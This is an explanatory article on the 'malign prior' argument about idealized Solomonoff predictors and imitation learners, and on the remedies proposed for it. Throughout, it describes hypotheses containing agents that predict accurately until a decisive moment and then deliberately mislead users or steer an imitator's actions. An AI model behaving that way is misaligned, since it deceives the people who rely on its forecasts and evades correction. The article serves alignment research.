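# Proposed remedies for malign hypotheses in idealized predictors and imitators

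## What is a malign hypothesis, and how could one take over an ideal predictor?

A malign hypothesis is a possible explanation of some data that contains goal-directed agents. Its predictions are correct until a moment those agents have chosen, when they make it predict wrongly in order to influence whoever relies on the prediction. The idea comes from the theory of ideal prediction, which studies how a reasoner with unlimited computing power should forecast the next item in a sequence. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), argued that the best-known ideal predictor would give such hypotheses a lot of weight, perhaps enough to control its most important forecasts. Researchers have since proposed remedies, including different starting assumptions and learners that ask a human for help when their hypotheses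 disagree. Others doubt Christiano's argument. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong last edited by the user abramdemski in February 2026, lists both defenses and rebuttals.

### Solomonoff prediction

The ideal predictor comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It receives a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives a probability that it will be 1. Almost any data can take this form, including a camera feed or a text. The predictor's hypotheses are all the programs that a fixed universal machine (a computer able to run any program) can execute, and each program's output is its prediction.

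Before any data arrive, a program that is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This assignment is the Solomonoff prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the resulting probability of a string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability of the next bit is then M of the string with that bit added, divided by M of the string so far. If the sequence so far is 0101, the predictor adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with 01010, does the same for 01011, and compares the totals. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs count most.

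A program may also give probabilities instead of definite bits. For such programs, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the predictor as a weighted vote, in which the forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. When the real bit arrives, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose hypothesis A has weight 0.2 and gives a 1 the probability 0.9, while B has weight 0.8 and gives it 0.3. The joint forecast is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. If a 1 arrives, A's weight rises to 0.18/0.42, about 0.43, and B's falls to about 0.57. If a hypothesis gave the observed bit probability 0, its weight becomes 0 and stays there. A hypothesis's weight before the data is called its prior weight, and its weight after the data is called its posterior weight.

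The procedure's guarantees depend on an assumption called realizability. This assumption holds when the true hypothesis, the one that gives the real probabilities of future observations, is in the predictor's class and has positive prior weight. For the Solomonoff predictor, this means assuming that some program could have generated the data.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full. Sterkenburg proves briefly that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can compute its forecast at each step and choose as the next bit one to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that the ideal still matters because Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there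 is a warning about real learners as they become more careful and open-minded. Sterkenburg is more reserved about the ideal. In his analysis, the predictor is provably reliable because it gives every hypothesis some weight, and it is unclear what its preference for short programs adds.

### Christiano's argument

A very short program can simulate a whole universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) estimates how short, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule and can form very complicated patterns. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented the rule in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes, which he admits is a guess, for a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction to read out one cell at long intervals. With the shortest version of the rule,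 the total is about 16 bytes, and his working range is 10 to 1,000. The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize long running times, so such a program can run long enough for intelligent life to evolve.

Suppose that agents with preferences evolve in one of these universes, spread through it, and learn its physics, which turns out to be simple. They can then infer that some short programs run their universe and print bits read from some part of it, and that they could decide what those programs print by arranging that part. They cannot see which part a given program reads, but they can rank the possible reading rules by simplicity and send the same message through many of the simplest at once. Xu gives an example for our own universe. Anyone able to move iron to the Moon controls the output of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic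 meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not.

If another civilization makes decisions with the Solomonoff prior, agents who control its forecasts can influence those decisions, which gives them a motive to take over the predictor. They would be especially tempted to manipulate a forecast that affects which computer program the civilization writes and runs next, since they might get it to run a program that brings them into existence.

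So the agents study which civilizations use such a predictor, with which version of the prior, and for which decisions. They do this by simulation if they have the computing power. They pick a target, work out what data its users will have collected, and broadcast exactly those data through their chosen channels. The program that contains the agents then predicts the users' observations correctly and keeps its weight through every update. When a crucial decision depends on the next prediction, the agents broadcast different data to influence it.

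Xu argues that a program which predicts well and then switches need not be longer than one which never switches, because nobody has to write the switch into it. The program specifies a physics, a starting state and a reading rule. The agents themselves plan to predict well and then deviate, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. However, if the agents choose their target at random among 2^k equally likely ones, only a fraction 2^(−k) of the program's weight goes to the right data, which has the same effect as making the program k bits longer.

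Agents might also have reasons not to try to influence the prior. Agents in different universes want different things, so their influence might cancel out, and agents who foresaw this would not try. Xu answers that weight falls off exponentially with length, so a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. The simulations might also take more resources than the influence is worth. Xu's reply to this doubt is weaker. He says that the resources needed are roughly fixed, that there are many universes to influence, and that some civilizations will have computing power to spare.

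### Where the advantage comes from

All of this is harmless if the true hypothesis is shorter than its malign rivals. Christiano thinks it might not be, because of the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the modeled universe to read off the learner's observations. To predict what a certain person will type next, a program could simulate the person and the room, the Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. Xu thinks the last may well be the shortest, because the universe began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. But that program must also locate one keyboard in all of space and time, which probably takes a very long bridge rule. Agents in another universe can make their bridge rule shorter by broadcasting from whatever spot is easiest to describe.

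This saving is smaller than it looks. Cohen and Hutter point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the agents still have to choose this keyboard from all the places they might have copied, and that the improbability of their choice adds as many bits as the bridge rule did. If the agents chose blindly, there would be no saving.

Jessica Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes the original problem as an "anthropic update". The agents can condition on the fact that somebody is feeding the string to a Solomonoff predictor with a specific prior, but the predictor cannot make this update on its own. The agents therefore waste no probability on data that nobody will use. Xu roughly estimates that perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior under which the agents' own universe has a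 short description, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing. This saves the agents 20 to 30 bits for the version of the prior and another 10 for the importance. Xu says he is not sure of the first figure, and the second is no more certain.

The shorter bridge rule is thus closely connected to the anthropic update, as Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, points out in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). A simulation hypothesis, on which agents run or stage a copy of the learner's situation, shortens the bridge rule because it explains why the learner finds itself at a point so suitable for an attack. Kosoy illustrates this with a story in her review of Xu's essay. A highly intelligent being wakes in a chalk circle, and wizards tell it that they have summoned it to save their world.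 The laws of that world are simple, and positing simulators would not explain them any better. But the being wonders why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid in some village. Simulators who wanted to influence the world's most powerful decision-maker would explain that very well.

Cohen and Hutter have a better objection, which the anthropic update does not address. Whatever distribution over important and exploitable situations the agents draw from, there is also a hypothesis that draws from it directly. That hypothesis would get the same advantage but contain no agents with a reason to deviate. They think it is much simpler, since the malign version must also describe beings willing to devote resources to a scheme whose success they can never check. They add that if the malign version were shorter, people ought to believe it about their own lives. Christiano holds that "important"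 takes a lot of program text to define, while agents who evolve in a simple universe arrive at the notion without anyone having to specify it. The two sides disagree about the relative length of two programs that nobody has written, and it is hard to see how either could settle the question by intuition.

### What a lead of ten bits does

Suppose the malign hypothesis has more prior weight than the true one. In Taylor's setup, people give the predictor a record from a sensor and ask it for the bits that a human in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year, so that they can have the answer without waiting. Let the true program be 500 bits long and the malign one 490, a length that already accounts for the chance that the agents choose this target. Realistic programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the ratio of their weights. The prior weights are 2^(−500)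 and 2^(−490), so the malign program starts out favored by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1.

Both programs predict every bit of the sensor record, so each update multiplies their weights by the same factor. The malign program's relative lead therefore stays the same, however much data the two agree on. Once the data have eliminated all other programs, the malign one has about 99.9% of the weight (1,024/1,025), and the true one has the remaining 0.1%.

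The next bit encodes whether to build a certain machine. The true program prints 0 and the malign one prints 1, so the predictor predicts 1 with 99.9% confidence, and its users build the machine. A year later the human leaves the room, having written 0. The malign program's weight falls to zero, the true program's rises to 1, and every later forecast is right. The predictor has made only one serious mistake, which its proven error bounds allow. Kosoy expects attackers to design their hypotheses to diverge from the true one only late, so that a long period of passive observation gives no protection.

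With the lengths reversed, the malign program would hold 0.1% of the weight and the forecast would be sound. But there may be many malign programs. If 1,024 of them, each 510 bits long, all deviate in the same way at the same point, their combined weight equals that of a 500-bit true program. The relevant quantity is the malign-to-true ratio, which is the total weight of all malign hypotheses divided by the weight of the true one. This ratio also depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg notes that two universal machines can differ by any factor in the probability they give to a particular sequence, so a program that is ten bits shorter than its rival on one machine may be longer on another. Xu's agents would target users whose machine happened to favor them.

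### The same problem in an imitator

A learner that copies behavior faces the same difficulty. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner that imitates a person or policy, called the demonstrator. Each of its hypotheses is a model of the demonstrator, a program that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each action the demonstrator might choose next. A model's prior weight can again be proportional to 2^(−length). At some steps, called queries, the learner has the demonstrator pick the action. A model's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the product of the probabilities it gave to the actions the demonstrator chose at the queries.

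A malign model of the demonstrator contains agents who reproduce the demonstrator's behavior up to a chosen step and then propose an action that serves them. If the imitator follows the weighted vote, it takes that action itself, with no user in between who might hesitate. The correction that came a year late in the sealed-room example may never come here, because the weights change only in response to the demonstrator's own choices. An imitator that acts at the decisive step without querying the demonstrator gets no evidence that its leading model was wrong.

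Realizability here means that the demonstrator's real policy is among the models, or as Cohen and colleagues put it, that the imitator "can conceive of the demonstrator." This is a weaker assumption than realizability for a learner that models the whole world. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced their paper, notes that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator. Still, Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

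### A fault of the prior, not of the search

The learner described so far considers every program and updates every weight correctly, so a malign hypothesis leads only because the prior and the data favor it. In practical machine learning, by contrast, a training procedure examines only a tiny part of the space of possible programs, and it may settle on one that pursues goals of its own even though a better one exists. Christiano, in the discussion under the same post, compares the search for a neural network to a search for the single most probable hypothesis, rather than a vote among all of them. Unlimited computing power would fix the faults of an imperfect search, but it would not remove a malign hypothesis's ten-bit lead in an ideal learner.

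Kosoy thinks the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior, which ignores running time. Xu, who calls that prior "very strange," leans toward thinking the problem is specific to it. In Kosoy's view, the attack needs a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations (and so need a bridge rule), and enough reasoning power to work out what agents in other universes would do. Any sufficiently powerful learner is likely to have the preference for simplicity and the reasoning power. Kosoy gives no proof, and she says that a formal analysis would have to drop realizability, since no real learner can simulate candidate universes exactly.

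Her comment under Taylor's post divides defense into two tasks. The first is to keep the posterior weight of the true hypothesis in the same range as that of the malign ones, for instance by changing the prior. The second is to act safely while both have appreciable weight. This is possible in principle because the hypotheses make different predictions at the moment of attack, and a learner can notice that. Success at the second task depends on the first. In the example of 500 and 490 bits, a cautious learner that considered only hypotheses with at least a thousandth of the total weight would ignore the true one, whose share is 1 in 1,025.

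## Does the predictor's proven accuracy already make it safe?

A theorem about Solomonoff's predictor seems to rule out malign hypotheses. It bounds the predictor's total expected error over an endless sequence by a constant proportional to the length of the true program. Error here means log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that arrived, it loses log₂(1/p) bits, so a forecast of one half loses one bit and a correct forecast made with certainty loses nothing.

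If the true program is deterministic and ℓ bits long, the predictor's total loss cannot exceed ℓ bits, however long the program's output x gets. The probabilities that the predictor gives to the successive bits of x multiply to at least M(x), so its losses add up to at most log₂(1/M(x)). M(x) is a sum of weights that includes the true program's weight, 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) and log₂(1/M(x)) is at most ℓ.

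When the true hypothesis gives probabilities, even a perfect forecaster suffers some loss, and the theorem counts only the excess. A comment under *Proof idea*, a post that treats neural networks as approximate Solomonoff predictors, sets out the general form, following Hutter:

Σ E[D_t] ≤ ln(1/w) = K ln 2, summed over all steps t.

D_t is the predictor's excess loss at step t (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the predictor's), w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and K is the length of its shortest program. The logarithms are natural, so K ln 2 nats equals K bits. The commenter adds that the first inequality holds for any prior that gives the true hypothesis positive weight. The bound holds mainly because of realizability, and the choice of prior only sets the constant.

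### What the bound allows

In the earlier example, the true program is 500 bits long and the malign one is 490. At the decisive moment, the predictor gave the correct bit, 0, a probability of 1/1,025. Its log loss on that bit was log₂(1,025), or about 10 bits, well within the 500 the theorem allows.

Those 10 bits don't worsen the predictor's guaranteed limit on total loss. Before the decision, the two programs had a combined prior weight of 1,025 × 2^(−500), which caps the loss on the whole sensor record at about 490 bits, compared with 500 for the true program alone. The malign program therefore lowered the cap by 10 bits on harmless data, and the extra loss on the one forecast that mattered only brought the total back up to 500. Averaged over a billion predictions, 500 bits is half a millionth of a bit per prediction.

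An exchange on this point followed Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). One commenter proposed a computable version of the predictor that gives equal weight to every program up to a fixed length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor in that class by at most the length, in bits, of the efficient predictor's program. The commenter therefore expected it to have no goals of its own. Another replied that a program with goals also predicts very well on average, so it can satisfy the bound and still choose when to make an error. He offered about $400 for a post explaining why the bound would exclude such programs, but the answer he received only restated the bound.

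The same difficulty affects newer bounds. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that holds even when the later data differ in kind from the earlier data. This is an improvement, since a decisive moment may look unlike anything the learner has met before. But the bound limits the sum of the learner's errors, so a learner can forecast accurately a million times and then make a new burst of errors on a new kind of data without exceeding it.

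Some harmful errors carry no penalty. Suppose users ask what would happen under each of two plans, and the malign hypothesis falsely predicts disaster under the better one. The users choose the other plan, so nobody observes the outcome that would have shown the prediction to be false. The hypothesis keeps its full lead and can do the same at the next decision.

### Whether enough data would help

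A reviewer of Xu's essay on LessWrong argued that enough data must rule out malign hypotheses. In the long run, no computable method predicts better than Solomonoff's in any computable world, so agents who use any of their influence to make false predictions eventually lose all of it. The reviewer concluded that users should give the predictor a great deal of data before asking it for anything, but conceded that nobody can calculate how much is enough.

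He also noted that the guarantee covers only computable worlds. The predictor is not computable, so the guarantee does not cover a world whose course depends on the predictor's output. Real decisions often involve such worlds. He concluded that malign hypotheses are a symptom of a more general problem, reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, and expected a good solution to that problem to remove them.

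Christiano answered that the attack needs only important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback and agents who can recognize those decisions. The agents then err only in those cases. He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if the predictor got feedback on every important decision and there was time to recover from a catastrophe.

The ten-bit example supports Christiano. The human in the sealed room writes the same answer whatever the predictor outputs, so the example has no feedback loop and can occur in a computable world. More data, such as a longer sensor record, eliminates a malign hypothesis only if it includes a case where the hypothesis errs.

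The reviewer came to like the discussion of feedback, but thought catastrophes were irrelevant. In his view, users need to be able to tell which decision is right in every class of cases that a malign agent could recognize. They could then train the predictor on such cases beforehand. Christiano replied that users must also find those cases, and that even people who can judge any given decision correctly may die the first time they face a case they had not thought to include in the training.

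### Whether the agents could carry it out

Others argue that no remedy is needed because malign hypotheses never get the lead. Cohen and Hutter argue this by comparing program lengths in a rebuttal published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist has a different doubt, about what the agents inside a malign hypothesis can know. These agents live inside a computer program, so they cannot run the uncomputable Solomonoff predictor either. Xu and Christiano describe them searching for civilizations that use this predictor, but at best they can search for civilizations that use a computable substitute.

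This causes two problems. First, if the substitute resembles the Solomonoff predictor, it runs many programs, including the agents' own. To foresee the decisive moment by simulation, the agents must simulate a universe that contains a predictor that contains them, and every layer slows the simulation. By the time it reaches the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment may lie in their own past. The agents therefore cannot foresee the ideal predictor, although they can influence it. Second, people who need answers in finite time prefer fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until life evolves is extremely slow. This prevents the agents from influencing practical predictors, even though they can foresee them.

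Critics replied that manipulation seldom needs a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of competence the government looks for and display them, without simulating it. Chess programs face a similar regress, because each player reasons about the other's reasoning, but they play well even if they treat the deeper moves as random.

For nostalgebraist, the question is whether the tiny effect this approximation leaves out would change the result only a little or change it qualitatively, as the thin layer of slow air around a wing does. He suspects that self-reference makes the change qualitative for the malign prior. His main critic, who called this the crux, suspects the opposite. Nobody has written down a model that would settle the disagreement. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives a separate reason for care in moving between the ideal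 and its substitutes. It argues that two defenses of the ideal are in tension, namely that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist.

If nostalgebraist is right, the uncomputable ideal may be safe for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. His objection is less reassuring about a computable learner that still favors simple programs and allows slow ones, since the agents could in principle reason about such a learner.

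Charlie Steiner thinks the problem is real but minor, and titled a 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* He made rough estimates of the lengths of the honest program and the manipulators' program. A person who takes in 10 million bits a second for 80 years gives the honest program about 10^16 bits to explain, while just writing down the state of the Earth's electrons would take around 10^51. Steiner therefore agrees with Xu that the honest program would simulate the whole universe. To his surprise, he estimated that the manipulators' program would be shorter.

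A comment under a later post, which cites Steiner's comparison, gives one reason to think the lead is small. If a civilization can copy its predictor freely, places that use one become common, and the anthropic update saves the attackers fewer bits. With unlimited copies, it saves them none. This protection depends on how widely people use the predictor, so a civilization with only one gets none.

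Christiano himself doubts that the problem will matter much in realistic cases. He argues that a learner whose hypotheses contain agents much smarter than itself uses its computing power poorly, which its designers would want to avoid anyway. This argument depends on competent engineering, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### Whether the predictor might be right

Before April 2025, Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, held the more radical view that the Solomonoff predictor reasons correctly. On this view, if the predictor gives serious weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation whose operators will interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too, and the predictor has not been attacked.

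He changed his mind, in part, after conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, especially with Sam Eisenstat. He came to see that the predictor lacks a piece of knowledge that people have. People know that anyone who reasons about the universe is part of it, so they aren't surprised that their observations come from the sensors of a reasoning being. Under the predictor's prior, the data could just as well have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The prior therefore gives too little probability to data from a reasoning being's sensors, which gives simulation hypotheses their advantage through the anthropic update.

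In related mathematical work, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses actions using Solomonoff's prior. Critics argue that AIXI fails when it is part of the world it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter try to formalize these failures and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They do not prove that malign hypotheses win, and Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" For such hypotheses to win, the attackers' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must also care about universes they can never visit, and perhaps coordinate with rival attackers.

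Wyeth also expects the attack to weaken over time. Pivotal moments that are simple to describe become rare, so a predictor that sees no interference gradually learns that it is not in that kind of simulation, though he admits this could take many years. Wei Dai, whom he quotes, thinks the simulators could avoid this by abandoning each simulation after interfering in it and starting a new one from the undisturbed history.

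In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (November 2024), David Matolcsi argues that even a predictor with the right beliefs could badly mislead its users. His story does not depend on program lengths. Humanity must choose between war with an alien neighbor and surrender, and asks an honest, superintelligent Oracle whether its President would approve of each choice ten years later. By ordinary reckoning, war would turn out better. But the Oracle reasons that short simulations of such moments take few resources, so most Oracles facing this question are probably simulated. It also judges that the aliens' values are more common than human ones among civilizations that might run simulations. Simulators with those values would show the President approving after surrender and disapproving after war. The Oracle therefore honestly predicts that the President would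 approve of surrender.

Solomonoff's prior is then one way of counting. The simulators in the story dominate the count because they run many copies, while Christiano's agents dominate it because their universe has a short description. Several commenters doubted that the Oracle could infer anything about the simulators' values. Matolcsi agreed that this step is speculative, but he expected a superintelligence to learn a little about those values and thinks that is enough.

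He thinks the main problem is that the humans asked for the wrong quantity. Suppose each real decision has a thousand simulated versions, and the real one affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. An Oracle that reports probabilities is about 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and answers accordingly. But if each case is weighted by how much depends on it, the real one counts a million times as much as all the simulated ones together. People who care about consequences should therefore act as if the situation were real, even if they share the Oracle's beliefs.

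This answers the claim that a correct predictor needs no remedy, but it does not fix the predictor. Users who see a forecast of 99.9% cannot tell how much of the figure comes from simulation hypotheses, so they cannot reweight it. Christiano thinks an agent that judges actions by their expected value could escape the attack, because malign hypotheses may dominate what it expects to observe without dominating what it cares about. He adds that the weakness returns if the agent has to learn its values by predicting a human. The weakness therefore applies to imitators, which have to learn their values this way.

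A commenter under Wyeth's post suggested that the fault lies in the agent's decision theory, not its beliefs. An agent could adopt a policy of never giving the simulators what they want, and simulators who foresaw this would have no reason to simulate it. The reply was that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and it gets that model from its prior. Under a malign hypothesis, the agent's model starts predicting that most available actions end terribly, which doesn't feel like blackmail to the agent. The commenter tried to express the policy as a counterfactual in which the agent ignores the simulators, but the two never agreed on what this would mean. A pure predictor couldn't adopt such a policy anyway, since its users make the decisions.

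A remedy therefore has to limit the harm at each step where an error would do serious damage, including steps whose outcome nobody will check. A limit on total error could do this only if it were smaller than the error from one decisive mistake. In the example, that would require the true program to be shorter than about ten bits.

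## Can a better prior take away the malign hypotheses' advantage?

The most direct remedy is to change the prior, because the forecast at the decisive moment would be sound if the true hypothesis started with much more weight than all its malign rivals together. The malign hypotheses' lead is a constant factor, as Kosoy points out in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Simplicity priors based on different programming languages also differ from one another by at most a constant factor, so a change of prior that theorists would usually ignore could remove the lead.

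The factor may be enormous. In episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy imagines attackers whose simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the ordinary one because its bridge rule is simpler. The simulation hypothesis then gets 2^100 times the weight of the ordinary one, so the predictor is practically certain that it is in a simulation.

Jessica Taylor works through a series of possible fixes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* and finds a counterexample or serious difficulty for almost every one.

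### Letting the predictor make the anthropic update

Taylor's first idea is to invent a "naturalized" version of Solomonoff induction that makes the anthropic update itself instead of leaving it to the attackers. In naturalized induction, the learner treats itself as part of the world. Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

An ordinary Solomonoff predictor does not reason this way, since its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations. In an example Kosoy gives Filan, somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. Under one hypothesis, the laws of physics stay the same. Under another, a physical constant changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss the second at once, because nothing in physics singles out this camera. But "all pixels are black" takes very few bits to specify in terms of the camera's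 output, so the predictor penalizes the second hypothesis only slightly.

A naturalized predictor would consider whole universes as if from outside, look in each for predictors like itself that have read the same string, and forecast what they read next. Suppose the malign program's ten-bit lead in the earlier example came entirely from the anthropic update. The naturalized predictor makes the same update for the true hypothesis, which also gains ten bits, so the lead disappears. Taylor doesn't say how to build such a predictor, and she adds that even a good one would be open to attack.

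### Copies and zoos

Suppose aliens guess the string x that the humans will have given their predictor. They build naturalized predictors of their own and feed each one x, followed by a message y. They choose a y that would let them take over the humans' system if the humans' predictor forecast it. If there are 1,000 of these predictors for each human one, 1,000 out of every 1,001 predictors that receive x then receive y. The humans' predictor can't determine which of them it is, so it forecasts y with 99.9% confidence.

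In Christiano's original story, the attackers win because a short program describes their universe. Here they win because they make many copies, so a fairer measure of program length doesn't stop them. In a comment on the post, Kosoy says he thinks the inference is reasonable for anyone who believes aliens have made many such copies.

The designers might tell the predictor to ignore simulations, if some test could tell simulated humans from real ones. Taylor answers that the aliens could use real planets, which such a test would not rule out. They could fill some of the many galaxies with "zoos", physical planets similar to those on which life evolves naturally. Nanobots in each zoo would influence what the human in the sealed room writes. Most physical Earths would then be zoos, where the aliens would choose the bits that follow x.

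### Weighting by importance

A single natural Earth will probably influence much more of the universe than a single zoo. The predictor could therefore give each possible location a weight proportional to how much depends on the decision made there. Matolcsi advised the users of his Oracle to reweight its answers in this way, but here the designers would build the reweighting into the predictor.

It is hard to choose the measure of importance. If some regions of space are more habitable than others, a predictor near the habitable ones should count for more, so the designers need to know which regions are valuable before the predictor has learned anything. Aliens can exploit any mistake in the measure, for example by giving each zoo access to a worthless region that the measure rates highly. If the measure rates this region at one five-hundredth of a natural Earth's prospects, a thousand zoos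 together have twice the weight of the natural Earth, and the aliens control two-thirds of the forecast.

Taylor compares the problem to acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate make bargains by reasoning about each other. Such a bargain can be a bad idea for someone who doesn't yet know which resources they value. She is pessimistic about getting the measure right before doing any induction, and says Christiano was too.

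Kosoy thinks nobody needs to write the measure by hand, because an agent with the right utility function would apply the right weights automatically. But she and Christiano both think the weakness returns if the agent has to learn its goals by predicting a human, so this only moves the problem to that step.

### Penalizing computation

A predictor should be able to forecast what one person in a room will write without modeling aliens. Taylor would like it to model only the person. A penalty on running time seems to encourage this, because a zoo hypothesis includes a large surrounding universe, which takes a very long time to simulate.

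A speed prior includes such a penalty. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) describes it as essentially a probability distribution that puts low probability on strings no fast program can produce. One simple version gives a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of length. If a direct model of the person in the room takes 10^30 steps, and simulating a universe until aliens evolve and take over the channel takes 10^60, then the second program's running-time penalty is about 100 bits larger, which would cancel the 100-bit saving in Kosoy's illustration.

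Taylor doesn't expect the speed prior to work, because a malign hypothesis could reason abstractly about the chance that Earth is in a zoo without simulating the aliens' universe. She imagines a program that specifies a physics and then applies something like a logical inductor to it. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that haven't been proved, including claims about the output of a long computation that hasn't been run. Such a program could be both short and fast. If it took 10^33 steps, the speed prior would penalize its running time by only about ten bits more than the direct model's.

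A reader objected that the abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they write in their zoos. The reader could not see how "simulate a zoo Earth whose bits aliens control" could ever have more prior weight than "simulate an Earth that aliens never control". The reader suggested that Taylor might have meant that each zoo hypothesis has about as much weight as the real Earth, and that there are many zoo hypotheses.

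The objection has some force. The reasoner must predict the whole record as well as the direct model does, so it needs an equally good model of the person, and it must also work out the aliens' plans. But it could estimate those plans without simulating them, and a crude guess at the aliens' message might be enough to mislead the users. This prior also penalizes the extra work only lightly, since a thousandfold slowdown adds only ten bits. Taylor's argument therefore shows that a mild penalty on time may fail, but nobody has calculated whether an abstract reasoner would beat the direct model. She finds it unclear how such reasoners would fit into a naturalized predictor, though she would find it strange if combining the two ideas solved the problem.

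A steeper penalty might do better. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing lets a network use the same few parameters in many places, as the Game of Life applies one rule to every cell. Taylor thinks a network with weight sharing that is large enough to simulate the Game of Life would have the same problem as Solomonoff induction. Without sharing, every step of the computation needs its own correctly set parameters, so each step adds to the penalty.

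In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain what he calls a daemon, an agent that predicts well only while this serves its goals. A simple argument against this is that the daemon has to work out that predicting well serves its goals, and a circuit that just predicts could skip this step and be smaller. But the smallest circuit for a hard task might itself search for a good algorithm. A fast search probably finds simple algorithms first, because they are the easiest to specify, and this would bring the preference for simplicity back inside the circuit.

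Penalties on computation also make the predictor worse at predicting. If the penalty is very steep, the best program may be a table of the data seen so far, which is useless for forecasting. Even a mild penalty lowers the weight of accurate physical theories, since quantum mechanics takes little text to state but a huge amount of computation to simulate. The guarantee that Filan and colleagues prove for their speed prior covers only sequences whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, and computing the prior itself takes doubly exponential time. A later design for an agent in a sealed room penalizes memory for a similar purpose.

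### Kosoy's automaton prior

Kosoy at first doubted that there was a large advantage to remove. If the laws of physics fit into a much shorter program once it includes simulators, she argued, then people probably are in a simulation. Christiano replied that the simplest good predictor for a given computer might work by reasoning about which parts of reality matter and attending to those, and this would be no reason to think that reality works that way. Kosoy withdrew her argument. She accepted that a simulation hypothesis can save many bits on the bridge rule, and sketched a prior intended to make this saving worthless. To draw a hypothesis from it:

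1. Draw a program h from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Draw a number of states n, with probability proportional to n^(−1−α), where α is much smaller than 1.
3. Draw a finite automaton with n states and a uniformly random transition table.
4. Feed the output of h to the automaton. What comes out is the hypothesis's prediction.

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and is in one of n states at each step. Its transition table lists, for each state and symbol, the state it enters next. It has no other memory and takes one step per symbol, so it is fast even if its table is intricate. Large automata are common because α is small. With α = 0.01, about 87% of the automata drawn have more than a million states.

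The program h represents the laws of physics, and the automaton represents the bridge rule. Kosoy expects the laws of physics to be short but perhaps very slow to compute, and a bridge rule to be quick to compute but perhaps very long to describe. Solomonoff's prior penalizes both for length. Kosoy's prior reserves a large description length for the bridge rule in every hypothesis, so she thinks a short description of the rule no longer gives an advantage.

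An automaton that reads bits and has 1,000 states has a table of 2,000 entries, each of which is one of those states. A typical table has no pattern and takes about 20,000 bits to write out, while a very regular one might be the output of a 50-bit program. Solomonoff's prior makes the regular table more likely by a factor of nearly 2^20,000. Kosoy's prior gives all tables with 1,000 states the same probability.

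She thinks it should be possible to prove that two agents with this prior, in the same universe and with roughly the same information, reach similar beliefs as α approaches zero. She told Filan that the malign prior problem is a failure of agreement, in which an AI sees the same evidence as its users but concludes from its own position that it is in a simulation, though the users have no reason to conclude this. The theorem would defend against this problem because attackers could not convince the AI unless the same evidence would also convince its users.

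Christiano had first thought of something very similar but found a problem with "giant" universes. A very short program can run every possible program by dovetailing, which means running the first program for a step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on. If this short program is the physics, its output contains the results of every computation, and the bridge rule only has to pick out the relevant one. When the prior doesn't penalize complexity in the bridge rule, a hypothesis can move all its complexity there and receive almost no penalty. He wasn't sure whether Kosoy's version avoided this.

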